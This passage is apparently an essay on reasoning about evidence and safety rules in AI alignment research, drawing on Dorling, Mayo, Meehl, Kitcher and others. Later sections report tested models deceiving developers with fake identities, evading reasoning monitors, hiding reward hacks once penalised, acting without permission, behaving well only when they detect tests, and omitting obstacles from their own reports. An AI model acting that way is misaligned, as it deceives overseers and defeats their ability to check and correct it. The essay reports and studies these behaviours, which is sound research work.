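The second figure is larger than the third because an inaccurate measurement of a true value of 36 is more likely to be near 36 than far from it. If Prout was wrong, there was no particular reason for the result to be near a whole number.

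Assume also that C and A are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the chemist's confidence in the other. Then

P(E | C) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008

P(E) = 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0082

P(C | E) = 0.0072 / 0.0082 ≈ 0.88.

The auxiliary can be true only if the core is false, so its posterior is

P(A | E) = 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.01 / 0.0082 ≈ 0.07.

The bad result barely reduces confidence in the core assumption but nearly eliminates confidence in the auxiliary. If the core's prior probability is 0.7 instead, the posteriors are 0.65 for the core and 0.21 for the auxiliary, so confidence in the auxiliary still falls more.

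People can rely on each auxiliary assumption every day and still reasonably give A a prior of 0.6, because A holds only if all of them do. In a handout for a talk, the psychologist Paul Meehl (2003) divided a test's assumptions into borrowed theories, instruments, the ceteris paribus clause and the particular experimental conditions. A team that is 88% sure of each of these four, and considers them independent, should be about 60% sure that all four are sound. The hypothetical shutdown test relied on at least three auxiliary assumptions, so 0.6 would not be a pessimistic figure for all of them together.

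### A run of failures

Repeated failures are easier to follow using odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Each failure multiplies the odds on the core by the likelihood ratio, P(E | C) / P(E | not C), which here is 0.008 / 0.01, or 0.8.

To go beyond the Prout case, suppose a research team has ten failures of this kind in a row. If its core started with a probability of 0.9, the odds in its favor are now 9 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.97, so the core is slightly more likely to be false than true. A core that started at 0.6 would fall below even odds after two failures.

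A successful prediction can raise the odds that the core is true. If the prediction was ten times more likely with a true core than with a false one, its success multiplies those odds by ten and offsets about ten failures. Dorling noticed this asymmetry in his own example. *The Duhem Problem* quotes his conclusion that a theory could survive a long series of such refutations with "only an occasional confirmation". This supports Lakatos's loose rule that new predictions need to come true only now and then. But a less surprising success offsets fewer failures, and one that was only 1.25 times more likely with a true core offsets just one.

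The illustration depends on strong assumptions about independence. The first is that each failure involves a fresh set of auxiliaries, with its own 40% chance of containing a fault. If the same auxiliary is involved every time, a second failure *raises* the core's probability, from 0.88 to about 0.94. This is because the team knows after the first failure that C and A are not both true, and from then on each further failure is twice as likely if the core is true and the auxiliary false (0.02) as it is if the core is false (0.01). So a team that blames one faulty benchmark for ten bad results can count them as only one test of its core, and it should have repaired or replaced the benchmark before running the other nine.

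The failures must also be independent, meaning that once we know whether the core is true, one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Ten experiments on the same model with slightly reworded prompts would not meet this condition.

The assumption that C and A are independent is doubtful even for Prout. *The Duhem Problem* points out that chemists believed in whole-number weights because of measurements, presumably made with much the same equipment and techniques that they later blamed for the chlorine figure. If the techniques were too poor to count against the theory, they were also too poor to support it, and 0.9 was too high. It adds that chemists on the Continent had always been more sceptical than the English. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake if they believe that networks are readable mainly because one tool has produced readable results, then blame that tool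 for a failure but keep all the confidence it gave them.

### What rival theories predicted

Dorling's own example was the moon, which seemed to be speeding up very gradually. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers treated the result as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and once it was corrected, the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers were only mildly embarrassed. They gave up an auxiliary assumption they had barely noticed, that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

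Using the same priors as before, 0.9 and 0.6, Dorling found that the apparent success would have raised Newton's theory to 0.996. The failure would have lowered it by less than 0.003, while the auxiliary fell to 0.003. In Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, he traced this to something he had at first underrated. Very few of Newton's rivals could explain the moon's behaviour either. Let s be the share of belief in rival theories that goes to those which would have predicted the anomaly with the auxiliary still in place. Then

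new odds on C = old odds on C / (1 + s × odds on A).

Dorling put s at about 1/50. Since the odds on A were 1.5, the odds on Newton's theory fell by only 3%. (The formula assumes that once the auxiliary is gone, the core and its rivals explain the anomaly equally well.)

Contrary evidence can lower the probability of the initially more probable assumption further than that of the more doubtful one. When Dorling reversed the priors, giving the core 0.6 and the auxiliary 0.9, the core still fell only to 0.56, while the auxiliary fell to 0.07.

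If the rivals did predict the anomaly, s is close to 1 and the core loses this protection. The anomaly then multiplies the core's odds by the probability that the auxiliary is false, which is 0.4 in these examples. The table extends each case to a series of failures, each with a new auxiliary.

| What the failure was like | Each failure multiplies the core's odds by | Failures until a core at 0.9 falls below even odds | Failures until a core at 0.6 does |
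|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no rival predicted it (the moon) | 0.97 | 75 | 14 |
| The core explains it somewhat better than its rivals do, if the auxiliary is false (chlorine) | 0.8 | 10 | 2 |
| The rivals predicted it | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |

Dorling thought the last row was typical of the social sciences. When workers' living standards rose, contrary to Marx's prediction, Marxists could not discount this as astronomers had discounted the moon anomaly, because almost everyone who rejected their theory had expected living standards to rise.

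Alignment is probably closer to Marx's situation than to Newton's. In the shutdown example, an obvious rival to the team's core assumption is that the training taught the model to comply only in situations like those it had practised, and this rival predicts the resistance. A similar rival exists for almost any claim that a safety method will generalise. A lead should check whether sceptics predicted a failure before excusing it by pointing to how long physicists stood by Newton.

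Dorling wrote that his 1979 paper was meant "to attack, not to defend" the cavalier attitude to refutation that he found in Lakatos and others. He thought that attitude was justified only under stringent conditions, including that the core's probability be well above one half and that no plausible rival could readily explain the anomaly. *The Duhem Problem* argues that these conditions make the method useless when scientists most need it, which is when they are choosing between serious rivals. This is slightly overstated, because the formula still gives an answer in those cases. The difficulty is getting the two sides to agree on what the rival predicted.

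### The worry that the numbers are arbitrary

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, treats calculations like Dorling's as homework exercises. She argues that for any episode in which scientists blamed an auxiliary, a Bayesian can find priors and likelihoods that make this rational. If the core and the auxiliary swap places in Dorling's figures, the same arithmetic blames the core, so Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame becomes the problem of justifying the numbers.

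Mayo is right that the arithmetic cannot justify its own inputs. But she changes more than Dorling did, swapping the likelihoods as well as the priors. When he swapped only the priors, the failure still counted against the auxiliary assumption rather than the core one. So the most important input is how strongly rival hypotheses predicted the failure, and people can argue about that by looking at what the rivals' supporters wrote beforehand. The prior matters more over a long run of failures, where starting at 0.9 rather than 0.6 means tolerating ten failures rather than two.

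Mayo's alternative does not use priors. On her account, a failure counts against the core only if the auxiliary has already passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have exposed any fault. She also distinguishes between having positive evidence that the auxiliary is faulty and merely lacking good evidence that it is sound, which people often confuse. She argues that astronomers in the moon case merely lacked good evidence that the auxiliary was sound, yet Dorling's posterior of 0.003 makes it look as though they had shown that tidal friction was responsible.

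This is a useful correction for alignment teams. If a team never checked whether the model could tell it was in a test, it has reason to suspend judgement on the core assumption and run the check, but the omission is not evidence that the model could tell. Mayo's approach is the better guide to what to do next in the laboratory. It is less helpful to a funder who has to decide on a renewal before the checks are finished and needs at least a rough idea of the odds.

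Results that people already know pose a further problem. Once someone is certain of a result, its probability for them is 1, and by Bayes's theorem it can no longer change their beliefs. To assess it as evidence, they have to imagine how likely they would have thought the result before they knew it. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) quotes Howson, who had defended subjective Bayesianism for decades, conceding that this problem is "actually intractable" and that the approach therefore fails as a foundation for a logic of confirmation.

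A team can avoid most of this trouble for experiments that haven't happened yet. Before the shutdown test, its members can write down how likely resistance is if their core assumption is true and how likely it is if the assumption is false, and ask a sceptic to do the same. The estimates may still be wrong, but nobody will have chosen them to suit the result.

### Meehl's condition

None of this explains what justifies a prior of 0.9. Meehl (1990), in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, gave an answer that requires no exact probabilities. He thought psychologists defended weak theories much too easily. He held that a Lakatosian defence is rational only if the theory has "money in the bank", meaning an impressive record, and shows no clear symptoms of degeneration.

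A theory earns this credit by predicting things that would be very unlikely if it were false. If a theory of the weather correctly predicts that it will rain next April, nobody will be impressed. If it correctly names the five days on which rain will fall, people will take an interest, and if it also gives the rainfall on each day to the millimetre, they'll take it very seriously. Meehl thought a near miss could earn credit too, because a forecast that was off by a millimetre would still be an amazing coincidence if the theory had no truth in it.

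In an example from Dorling's paper, the Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could explain why. Physicists still took the result as strong support for the idea, because without such currents they had no reason to expect anything like the measured effect. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the factor of two.

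Meehl also proposed a rough index for such records, which Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets out. It begins with the range of values that were plausible before the test, which Meehl called the *Spielraum*. For a single test,

closeness = 1 − (error / plausible range)

intolerance = 1 − (width of the predicted interval / plausible range)

score = closeness × intolerance.

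The error is the distance from the observed value to the nearest edge of the predicted interval, or zero if the value falls inside the interval. A theory's record is its average score, reported with the number of tests.

Suppose one alignment team predicts that a model will accept shutdown in 90–95% of unfamiliar tasks, and another predicts only that it will do so in more than half. The plausible range is 0 to 100%, and the observed figure is 88%. The first team's prediction was wrong, but it scores 0.93 (a closeness of 0.98 times an intolerance of 0.95). The second team's correct prediction scores only 0.5 (a closeness of 1 times an intolerance of 0.5). The first team seems to deserve the higher score because it told people much more about the model.

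A weakness of the index is that it measures risk against the whole range of plausible values, not against what other people expected. If every previous model had accepted shutdown about 90% of the time, the first team could have made its prediction without a theory and still received the same score. Meehl considered the index tentative. His verbal principle, that the fact must be improbable without the theory, is the better test.

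Meehl's warning about vague predictions applies to alignment too. He argued that in psychology almost everything is correlated with almost everything else. When researchers gave a personality questionnaire to thousands of people, men and women differed significantly on all but 43 of its 550 items. With enough data, then, a theory that predicts only that one group will score higher than another has about an even chance of success, even if the theory is worthless. People can cheaply test a language model on thousands of prompts, and almost any retraining is likely to shift its scores a little. "Our method will make the model more honest" is therefore a weak prediction of this kind. If it would come true half the time even if the core were false, its success can at most double the odds that the core is true, which offsets about three failures like the chlorine one.

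Few of the premises that Google DeepMind and Christiano wrote down have a record that would meet Meehl's standard. Approximate continuity comes closest because the forecast of a model's average error was accurate, but that success does not extend to single tasks. ARC also outperformed sampling, but on networks with random weights, which differ greatly from trained ones. An agenda built on corrigibility would need a similar record, such as a series of correct numerical predictions, different from those of sceptics, about how models behave in new kinds of situation.

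A premise's good record also supports it only over a limited range of conditions. Newton's theory had the best record in science when Le Verrier used it to predict the planet Vulcan, but it failed near the sun. Alignment researchers test their premises on models whose work people can still check. Success there supports keeping a premise for the next generation or so of similar models, but it is much weaker evidence about systems whose work nobody can evaluate.

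### Working on a theory without believing it

An obvious objection to Meehl's condition is that a new agenda cannot meet it, because it has no track record yet and must keep working through early failures to build one. Newton's first models of the planets would have scored badly. *The Duhem Problem* mentions that James Clerk Maxwell continued to develop theories he knew had done poorly in tests, hoping they would eventually succeed.

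The philosopher Larry Laudan dealt with this by distinguishing accepting a theory (treating it as true) from pursuing it (working on it to see what it can do). *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) explains that in *Progress and Its Problems*, Laudan suggested it is rational to pursue a research tradition if its rate of progress, or how effectively its theories solve problems over time, is higher than that of any rival. It can therefore be rational to pursue a young tradition while still accepting an older one.

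von Eckardt criticised the rule, with the dispute over cognitive science in mind, and it does fit alignment awkwardly. An agenda that has existed for a year and solved two toy problems has a spectacular rate of progress, and one that nobody has tried yet has none at all. Researchers can also improve their rate by choosing easy problems. But the distinction is sound even if the rule isn't. Christiano gives less than even odds to his bet that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable, so by Dorling's conditions he would have no right to defend it against refutation. He can still reasonably work on it, because the benefits would be large if it succeeded and he has said what he thinks the odds are.

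In *Rational Endorsement*, Will Fleisher describes the state of mind this requires. His example is Ellie, an imaginary entomologist who studies the brightly coloured Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and she thinks they are probably right. A newer theory is that the moths use their colours to signal to each other. Hardly anyone is working on it, so she takes it up. She defends it in print and sometimes even asserts that it is true. Away from work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

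Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement. A person who endorses a claim within a field of research is disposed to assert it and feels obliged to defend it. She reasons from it, plans her research around it, and doesn't give it up at the first serious objection. She must not know it to be false, and she must aim to promote healthy inquiry. One can rationally endorse a claim one thinks is more likely false than true, though it would be irrational to believe it. Her reasons can include the good of the field as a whole, such as when too few people are exploring an idea. *Intellectual courage and inquisitive reasons* adds that a theory may be promising because it suggests fruitful new research, and that reasons like these distinguish courageous researchers from reckless ones.

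Endorsement avoids much of the worry about arbitrary priors because it doesn't require a high one. A lead can lower the probability of the core after every failure, as the arithmetic requires, and still continue the work. After ten failures, the team in the earlier illustration could report that it now gives its core a probability of 0.49 and would like to try for another year, and a funder could weigh that request. It would be dishonest for the team to report 0.9 because it needs the money.

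The condition that the claim must not be known to be false is too weak by itself. Because of Duhem's problem, researchers hardly ever know that a core assumption is false, so this condition alone would let them endorse it forever. Fleisher also requires that endorsement serve healthy inquiry, but this sets only a vague limit, and the people most committed to an idea are poorly placed to say when their commitment has stopped being healthy.

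Fleisher confines endorsement to a field of research, and if Ellie is wrong about moths, her mistake has little effect outside entomology. Alignment researchers often work for or advise the companies that decide whether to release a model, so their mistakes can do harm outside their field. A researcher who endorses the claim that a training method makes models corrigible may properly use it as a premise in planning her next experiment, but to use it in arguing that a model is safe to release, she needs to believe it and have the evidence that belief requires.

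## When a fixed safety requirement beats case-by-case judgement

A safety requirement makes no predictions, so researchers can't justify protecting it as they would a factual claim, by showing that its risky predictions came true. If a company decides that nobody may release a model that resists shutdown, no experiment will confirm the decision. A lead has to defend it by its consequences. This is awkward because, for almost any requirement, someone can think of a case where breaking it would do no harm.

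The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) that if a rule is worth following only because it usually leads to good results, then following it while knowing that breaking it would turn out better is "superstitious rule-worship". This seems right when people know the outcome, but people who grant exceptions to safety requirements are mostly estimating it. They may do worse by estimating than by refusing every time, because they will misjudge some cases and may be unable to undo a mistake. Commercial or other pressure also leads people to propose the exceptions most likely to fool whoever is deciding, and some exceptions destroy the evidence that would have shown the decision was wrong.

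### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a team asks for an exception to a requirement. Let G be the gain from granting it if it turns out to be safe, L the loss if it turns out to be unsafe, and p the probability that it is safe. Refusing brings neither the gain nor the loss. Granting the exception is therefore better on average when

pG > (1 − p)L,

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + G).

An exception is worth making only if the odds that it is safe are greater than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. If the loss equals the gain, the exception need only be more likely safe than not. If the loss is 9 times the gain, the exception must be more than 90% likely to be safe, and if it is 999 times the gain, more than 99.9%.

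A company that waives a requirement whenever p passes this threshold is still judging case by case, with a high bar. Refusing to consider any exceptions makes sense only if the company has reason to distrust its estimates of p, or if the threshold is so high that nobody could tell whether a case had passed it.

### Losses nobody can undo

An irreversible mistake has a large L, since the loss includes whatever people could have gained later by choosing differently. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined the decision whether to develop a natural area. People who wait can still build next year, when they may know more about what the area is worth. If they build now, that knowledge will come too late to use. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing this option counts against building even for someone who doesn't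 mind risk.

The same asymmetry exists in AI. A company that holds a model back can release it next month. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can withdraw the model later, though it can't undo harm already done. But once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone may have a copy, and the company can't recall them. So the threshold for an exception should be higher for publishing weights than for offering the same model as an online service.

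Refusal can be irreversible too. If a model would have helped doctors, some patients may die while the company waits. G should include those patients, so the formula still works, but calling a risk irreversible isn't enough to settle an argument. Treating L as infinite doesn't help either. The threshold then becomes 100%, and the same reasoning forbids every action with any chance of leading to the same disaster, which may well include refusing. Irreversibility raises the threshold by a finite amount that somebody has to estimate.

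### A judge who is nearly always right

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out that any rule gives the wrong result in some cases. A restaurant that bans dogs to keep its customers from being disturbed will turn away some quiet dogs and admit some noisy people. Schauer defended rules because people make mistakes too, so the ban can still be worth having if staff deciding case by case would make more mistakes, or worse ones.

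Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests for exceptions to a safety requirement, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. A judge approves 95% of the safe requests and 5% of the unsafe ones. That is 855 safe approvals and 5 unsafe ones, so 99.4% of the judge's approvals are correct.

Refusing every request gains and loses nothing. The judge's decisions are worth 855G − 5L in total, so they beat the rule only if

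L < (855 / 5)G = 171G.

The figure of 171 is the product of two ratios that a lead can estimate separately. The odds that a request is safe before review are 9 to 1, and the judge is 19 times as likely to approve a safe request as an unsafe one.

For many ordinary decisions, 171 is a generous limit. If each safe exception lets the company release a product early and earn $10 million, the judge beats the rule as long as the average wrong approval costs less than $1.71 billion. A fixed rule would therefore be a bad way to handle most software bugs. But some people in AI safety worry about far greater losses, and for losses that large, a judge who is right 99.4% of the time is not good enough. If the unsafe approvals are scattered at random, the chance of at least one reaches 50% after only about 119 approvals.

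It is also hard to find out how good a judge is. If L is 1,000 times G, the judge must approve fewer than about 0.86% of unsafe requests. To be 95% confident that it does, the company would have to test it on about 350 requests known to be unsafe and see it reject every one. The company might be able to collect that many examples of a chatbot giving bad advice, but nobody has 350 examples of an AI system permanently escaping human control.

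People who write rules also make mistakes. They decide earlier than the judge and know less about the case, so a fixed rule may be a worse-informed judgement. In the example, the rule turns away 900 safe requests to stop 100 unsafe ones, which is a great waste if the people who wrote it overestimated L. But the rule's mistakes are easier to notice and correct. A team whose safe request is refused will complain, and the company can reconsider, whereas a wrong approval may go unnoticed until the damage is done.

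### Pressure on the judge

The 5% error rate is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to change the judge's mind. In practice, people choose which exceptions to ask for, and they argue hardest for the ones that would earn or save them the most.

In 1985, after finding damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. According to the presidential commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger*, managers then waived the constraint for flight after flight. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven people died. Each earlier waiver had seemed to work out, which made the next one easier to grant.

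Suppose that pressure of this kind raises the share of unsafe requests that the judge approves from 5% to 20%. The judge then approves 20 unsafe requests instead of 5, so the largest loss for which judgement is still better than the rule falls by three-quarters, to 855/20, or about 43 times G. The judge's approvals are still right 97.7% of the time, so someone who looked only at the overall record might not notice the change.

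Pressure can also change which requests people make. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the mechanism in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a founding work in the debate over whether governments should follow fixed rules or do what seems best at each moment. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that people not build houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, its best option is to pay for flood defences. People foresee this, so they build. If the government could commit itself never to pay, they would not build there.

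The mechanism Kydland and Prescott described, though not with AI in mind, could operate in any company that considers exceptions after a team has spent heavily on training. Teams that expect an exception have less reason to build a model that doesn't need one. If this raises the number of unsafe requests from 100 to 300 in every 1,000, and the judge still approves a fifth of them, the limit falls to about 11.

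| Policy | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Beats the fixed rule if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 900 | 100 | 9 × G |
| Judge without pressure | 855 | 5 | 171 × G |
| Judge under pressure | 855 | 20 | 43 × G |
| Judge under pressure, with more unsafe requests | 665 | 60 | 11 × G |

With all the pressure included, careful judgement is barely better than approving everything was at the start.

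In alignment, some of the pressure could come from the AI system itself. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute. In simulations, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often appeared to know it was in a simulation, so the tests don't establish that it would treat real reviewers this way. But they are a reason not to assume that a judge's error rate will stay constant as the systems under review become more capable.

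The traditional remedy is precommitment, or restricting one's own later choices. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its standard example from Homer. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. He expects his judgement to fail only at that particular time, so he makes the decision beforehand.

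### OpenAI's release standard

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026, while preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it said it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

*GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Jain said the model had got worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It did poorly on alignment tests. It also tended to continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that Jain's team had found what the company considered high levels of deception.

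OpenAI was under considerable commercial pressure. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and Jackson reports that some users were already promising to switch to models from its rival Anthropic. A company can also expect to keep most of the profit from a successful release, while outsiders bear much of the harm from a bad one. If it counts only its own losses, it will set its threshold too low.

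OpenAI kept to its standard, though the standard may not have been a fixed rule. The Associated Press describes OpenAI as needing to balance the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like case-by-case judgement. The decision also cost less than it appeared to, because OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it was giving up some months of sales rather than the whole investment. In the formula, this makes G small and the threshold high.

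The obvious objection to precommitment is that nobody outside the company can hold it to its commitment. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and under the same pressure it could have lowered the standard instead of granting an exception to it. Elster came to a similar view about politics in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he warned that constitutions often bind people other than those who wrote them, and may have no power to bind anyone. Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision, but that no private company should make such decisions, because its competitors have a strong incentive to be less careful. He would have governments assess models before release.

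This objection is largely correct, so there is a limit to what an internal rule can achieve. Publishing a requirement can't stop a company from abandoning it, but it does make the retreat visible. The company can approve an exception in a private meeting, but once it has published its standard, it has to either change the text or be caught breaking it.

### Breaches that hide their own effects

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a model writes that it will pass a programming test by tampering with the test. If developers penalise that sentence in training, the model may learn to leave it out and tamper anyway. Google says in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and reports what happened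 when a training run did so by accident.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In this run, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut the developers didn't intend) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, mentions of such shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of the model's answers that usually go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

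To combine these figures roughly, suppose the 26% rise means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, which is uncertain because those features are an indirect sign. For every 100 shortcuts it took at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a 61% fall and concluded that the penalty was working.

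In a similar comparison run, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall, although two runs of a small experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

This kind of breach is worse than an ordinary mistake because it prevents correction. Case-by-case judgement can improve if judges learn which approvals were wrong. Here a wrong approval looks like a success, so the judge becomes more confident and approves the next request more readily. In the worked example, the company would keep believing that its judge approved 5% of unsafe requests, whatever the true figure was.

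A fair objection to the rule is that nobody would have these numbers if everyone had always obeyed it. Google learned what the penalty does because someone accidentally applied it. The best answer is for a company to forbid the penalty in any model that it will release or use for real work, but allow deliberate experiments on small models that it will then delete. Researchers in such an experiment can also check the model's answers directly, as Google did, so they still have evidence that the penalty doesn't affect.

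Another objection is that the evidence may have been poor from the start. Cheng reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because there was no benchmark for it yet. If a model can control its reasoning that well, its developers may be preserving a record that was never reliable. This doesn't justify damaging the record further, but it makes the requirement less valuable than it seems.

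### When a fixed rule does harm

A safety requirement can outlast the reason for it. The rule against penalising a model's written reasoning is worth keeping only while monitors can learn something from that reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, discusses OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz still thinks that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage, so the rule has a purpose for now. If that stopped being true, developers who kept the rule would be giving up a training method to protect evidence that was no longer useful. This is a particular danger for any requirement that people intend to be permanent, as some intend human control to be.

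People can also satisfy the letter of a requirement without serving its purpose. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it announced the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and expects its guidelines to change. The requirement is sensible, but a hurried team could meet it with two hundred pages that nobody reads critically.

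Models can also meet a standard without serving its purpose. If a company will release any model that scores well enough on alignment tests, a model will pass even if it behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI found that the newer model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, though the scores alone can't show whether he is right.

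A fixed rule can also keep something safer out of use. *Differentiated Regulation* (1982), by the economist Howard Gruenspecht, examines emission standards that applied only to new cars. Stricter standards made new cars more expensive, so people kept their older, dirtier cars longer, and pollution could rise for a time. A release standard that applies only to new AI models could have a similar effect. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers went on using GPT-6 Astra. This didn't reduce safety, since Jain said the newer model was worse. But if a new model fails a fixed standard and is still safer than the one already on sale, holding it back leaves people using the more dangerous model. The company should then apply the standard to the old model as well, or compare the new one with whatever people would otherwise use.

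Design rules can also block safety measures. A ban on systems that act without human direction, for instance, might rule out an automatic cut-off that could stop a runaway program faster than any operator.

All these harms are reasons to change a rule, but addressing them doesn't require letting anyone waive it for a particular case. To keep changes from serving as waivers, Kydland and Prescott proposed that legislators be free to change the rules of economic policy, but that a change take effect only after two years, when nobody could use it to solve today's problem. Two years is too long for AI, because a safety method may be out of date sooner than that. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so even a delay of three or four months would probably outlast the commercial pressure to release any one model.

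## How many researchers should share an assumption

A research lead can have good grounds for protecting an assumption and still be wrong about it. The field loses one team's work if other agendas depend on different assumptions, but if they all depend on hers, they all fail and nobody has an alternative under way. So a funder needs to consider how many people work under an assumption as well as how well supported it is.

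### Kitcher's chemists

In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Thirty years later Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced that theory. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined that on 23 April 1787 an experiment by Lavoisier shifted the evidence from 0.51 to 0.49 in favour of phlogiston to 0.51 to 0.49 against it. If all chemists work on the better-supported theory, they all change sides as soon as they hear the news. Kitcher called this a badly run community, even though each chemist is being reasonable. When the evidence is so evenly balanced, some people should work on the theory that is slightly behind.

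Kitcher thought a stubborn minority could be useful even when the evidence was strongly against it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway, and geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's choice was irrational.

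To work out how large the minority should be, Kitcher described chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and have two methods to choose from. If n of them use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance it would have with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N chemists in all, the best number to put on the first method is then

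n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

As an invented example, suppose there are 50 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 0.6 for one method and 0.3 for the other. The best split puts about 28 chemists on the first method and 22 on the second, which gives the community an 83% chance of finding the structure. If all 50 choose the more promising method, the chance is only 60%. So the community should put over two-fifths of its people on a method that is half as promising.

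Kitcher argued that selfish chemists might produce this split, even though high-minded chemists who each pick the method most likely to work won't. If the selfish chemists all want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, a chemist in a crowded group can improve her chances by moving to a smaller one. With the numbers above, chemists stop moving when 36 use the first method and 14 use the second, which gives the community an 81% chance of success. The 14 don't have to believe in the second method, because researchers can pursue an idea without believing it.

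### Credit as an incentive to spread out

Michael Strevens applied this reasoning to how scientists give credit. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all the prestige, even if others worked just as hard and finished second. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens argued that the rule helps society by allocating researchers efficiently among programmes, though it looks wasteful and rather cruel. Rubin and Schneider explain in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2021) that scientists weigh a programme's odds of success against the credit they could expect if it succeeded. More of them join the promising programmes, but some still work on the others.

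For this to work, scientists must know how many people are already in each programme. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested what happens when they don't. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier project and a harder one, where each scientist could see only those within a set range. When the range was about 24 units, enough to see everyone, the scientists divided themselves sensibly. At 12 units or less, most chose the easier project, although the harder one needed more people. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project. A scientist who sees only a few of the people on a popular project overestimates the difference she would make by joining it.

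In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens later examined ways the system can fail, including cases where far too many researchers end up in one programme. Rubin and Schneider add that scientists credit whoever they associate with a discovery, so well-connected people can collect prestige that belongs to others, which can also distort the division of labour. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication. This is especially dangerous when many agendas rely on the same early result, because nobody earns much credit by checking it.

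These criticisms apply to alignment. Companies do much of the work and publish only part of it, so a researcher choosing a topic probably knows about only a small part of the field's work. A funder who reads every application can see more of the field than the applicants can, and has little reason to assume that their ambitions will lead them to choose different topics.

### Zollman's simulated scientists

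Kitcher's chemists know from the start how promising each method is. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in which scientists have to find out. It is based on "bandit problems", named after slot machines, in which a gambler can learn how often a machine pays only by playing it. Each simulation runs as follows:

1. Every scientist starts with a random opinion of how often each of two methods succeeds.
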